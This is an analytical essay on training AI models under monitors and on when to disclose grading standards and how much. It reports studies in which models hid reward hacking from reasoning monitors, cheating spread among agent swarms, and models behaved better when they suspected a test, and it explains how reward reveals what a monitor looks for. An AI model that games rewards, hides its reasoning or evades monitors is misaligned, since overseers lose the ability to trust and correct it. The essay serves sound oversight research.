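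In a comparable run after Google had stopped exposing the reasoning to this pressure, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, although it comes from one pair of runs. Google cites this result to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Naru News describes a 2025 OpenAI study with a similar result, in which penalising a model's reasoning reduced cheating but didn't end it, and the model stopped mentioning cheating in its reasoning.

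Even without such an accident, developers may not know how far they can rely on a model's reasoning. Cheng points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has more control over its written reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet.

### Why a rewarded verdict is a disclosure

A policy can learn what a monitor reads from a penalty, without anyone describing the monitor. Suppose a policy writes four answers to a coding problem, all of them hacks that pass the tests, so each earns 1 point. A monitor reads the reasoning and takes the point away from the two answers whose reasoning discusses the hack. The scores are now 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so GRPO gives an advantage of +1 to each answer that kept its point and −1 to each answer that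 lost it.

Every answer in the group is a hack, so the update can only make silent hacks more likely and openly discussed ones less likely. After enough groups like this, the policy will behave as if it had been told that a monitor reads its reasoning and what the monitor looks for.

Information theory limits how much a monitor's verdicts can reveal about it. If the monitor flags one answer in ten, each verdict carries at most about 0.47 bits of information, because most verdicts are predictable. Over 10,000 answers, this adds up to about 4,700 bits. Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so the verdicts could carry as much information as a 4,700-letter description of the monitor. The real amount will be lower, since many verdicts repeat what earlier ones revealed.

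In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) considers an agent that is rewarded for completing a mission and penalised when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If violations still increase the agent's net reward on average, training favours treating safety rules as obstacles to get around rather than as evidence of what its developers intended. More training can then make the agent less safe, because it becomes better at evading the monitor. Baum thinks improving the monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive.

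Keeping the reasoning out of the grading removes the direct pressure on it, but Baum argues that training can still favour motivated reasoning, in which a model reasons toward a convenient conclusion. GRPO, for example, applies an answer's advantage to all the text the policy wrote, including the reasoning. If the policy writes an argument that a rule doesn't apply, breaks the rule and earns a high score without being caught, the update reinforces the argument along with the violation.

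A developer can still use the verdicts without making them part of the reward, for instance by pausing the run, reading the flagged answers and fixing the task that made the hack possible. The policy can then no longer hack that task, and it learns much less about how the monitor works.

### Explaining the standard but not the detection

A company that forbids its staff to accept gifts from suppliers can explain the rule, the reason for it and how it applies to a free lunch without revealing how its auditors detect gifts. Similarly, an AI developer can explain a standard to a model without revealing how it detects violations. For example, it can tell a model that writes code to make the program work and leave the tests alone, because users rely on the tests to find faults, while keeping secret which records a monitor examines and what it searches for.

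An honest policy needs to know the standard, and the reason behind it helps in unusual cases. Details of how breaches are detected don't clarify the task, but they show a policy that is willing to break the rule which breaches nobody will notice. Such a policy can then pass by changing what the monitor sees, which is usually easier than doing the task well.

A monitor's written reasons may mix an explanation of what the policy did wrong with the evidence that revealed it. For example, the monitor might write that the policy altered a test so that a faulty program would pass, and then list the evidence for this. The developer can show the policy the explanation and keep the evidence in a log. The policy still learns that the monitor can detect this particular breach, so the separation is never complete.

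Describing a breach has risks of its own. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat:

- Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did.
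- On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.
- In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Vaid varied what the agents saw of each other's work but did not vary how a reviewer explained its decisions. Still, a rejection message that reproduces a cheat shows it to everyone who reads the message. Naming the rule an agent broke and explaining why it matters is probably safer than quoting the offending code.

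It is harder to separate the standard from the detection method when a rubric measures quality. The criterion "Explains the agent, the environment and the reward" describes both a good answer and what the judge will look for. The developer can safely disclose it if the judge can tell a real explanation from a list of the three words. Otherwise, the criterion works partly as a detection method, and the developer could tell the policy only the purpose, such as helping a beginner to understand the idea, and keep the checklist hidden. Hiding the checklist would slow learning on hard questions, where Hou and colleagues found that showing a policy its failed criteria helped.

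### Teaching a standard and its reasons

Reward can leave a policy with the wrong idea of a standard even when every verdict is correct. Suppose a policy loses points 1,000 times for editing tests, and the monitor never misses a case. At least three rules would earn full marks:

- Make the program work, because users rely on the tests.
- Never change a test file.
- Never change a test file while a monitor is running.

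The rules lead to different behaviour when a user asks the policy to correct a faulty test, or when nobody is monitoring. Unlike more verdicts of the same kind, a stated reason can distinguish between the rules, provided that the policy acts on it.

OpenAI tried teaching models a written standard in a method called deliberative alignment, which it introduced in December 2024. It works roughly as follows:

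1. A model answers prompts with the relevant safety specification in view and reasons about how it applies.
2. A judge that has the same specification selects the best answers.
3. Training teaches the model to produce this reasoning and these answers without the specification in its prompt.
4. Reinforcement learning follows. The judge again uses the specification, but sees only the final answer and not the reasoning.

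Deliberative alignment, like the RuscaRL method, shows the model a text and then withdraws it, but the text sets out general rules rather than a marking scheme for one question. OpenAI hid the model's reasoning from the judge in step 4 to reduce the risk of teaching the model to write deceptive reasoning. OpenAI reported that models trained this way resisted more attempts to get round their safety rules and refused fewer harmless requests.

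In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, used the method to teach models not to act covertly, for example by hiding relevant information from the user. In a varied set of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for the reasoning model o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini. But the trained models wrote more often that they might be in a test, and they behaved better when they thought so. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model takes a situation to be real.

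A model that has learned a standard may also go back to guessing what its grader wants. The researchers trained one such model further to improve its capabilities. Afterwards, it often tried to work out a test's purpose and grading criteria instead of doing the task. In a test for deliberate underperformance, it often seemed to conclude, wrongly, that it was supposed to do badly.

These results show that training on a standard can change behaviour a great deal, but they don't isolate the effect of the reasons. That would require training two copies of a model on the same rules and examples, with explanations for only one of them, and then testing both on cases the examples didn't cover. Baum also doubts that alignment training will be enough, because an agent that can distinguish it from training on ordinary tasks could learn to follow the rules only during alignment training.

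OpenAI now wants its models to rely more on underlying values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published on October 29, 2026, reorganised the company's public guidance on model behaviour to follow five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

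The new document describes what OpenAI hopes to teach its models, but is not yet evidence that the teaching works. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI said its current models don't fully reflect the new version, and that it is exploring training methods to help models internalise the principles.

The choice of examples may matter as much as the reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", where several considerations point to the same answer. Such examples don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. They have the same weakness as the 1,000 penalties for editing tests, because a model could get every example right while following the wrong rule.

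### What openness gains and what secrecy protects

Mowshowitz could make this criticism because OpenAI publishes its standard. The review compares the old and new versions line by line, which nobody outside the company could have done with a private document. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a related reason for publishing, that more people should be able to understand AI and help shape it. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that advances in AI capabilities must not make AI harder to scrutinise.

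A developer also has practical reasons to be honest with its models. GPT-5.5 sometimes suspected a trap when Højmark and colleagues told it what its grader preferred. If developers often give models false information about oversight, models may come to distrust true information too. A strongly reward-seeking model could also learn that a stated standard is worth following only when the grader enforces it.

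Withholding information doesn't require deception. A university can publish the syllabus and marking criteria, announce the exam date and keep the questions secret. Students know that the questions are being withheld and why. A developer can likewise tell a model that monitors and held-out tests exist, explain what they are for and decline to describe them.

The case for secrecy is strongest for held-out tests, because using a test in training changes what its results mean. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the physicians' criteria showed a large decline in quality while the rubric score rose. If training had also rewarded those criteria, a high score on them might have meant only that the policy had learned to satisfy that judge as well.

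A test can lose its value even if its questions stay secret. Suppose a test catches 90% of unsafe models, and a developer has a training method that produces only unsafe ones. Each model has a 10% chance of passing. If the developer keeps training new models until one passes, and the test's errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that an unsafe model passes within ten attempts. The developer should therefore count the attempts and confirm any pass with another test that wasn't used to choose the model.

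Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding a test's mistakes. A developer can reduce this problem by giving independent auditors confidential access, or by publishing each test after replacing it. The developer should be wary of reusing a published test, because a policy may quickly return to exploiting old weaknesses, as Beigi and colleagues' coding policy did.
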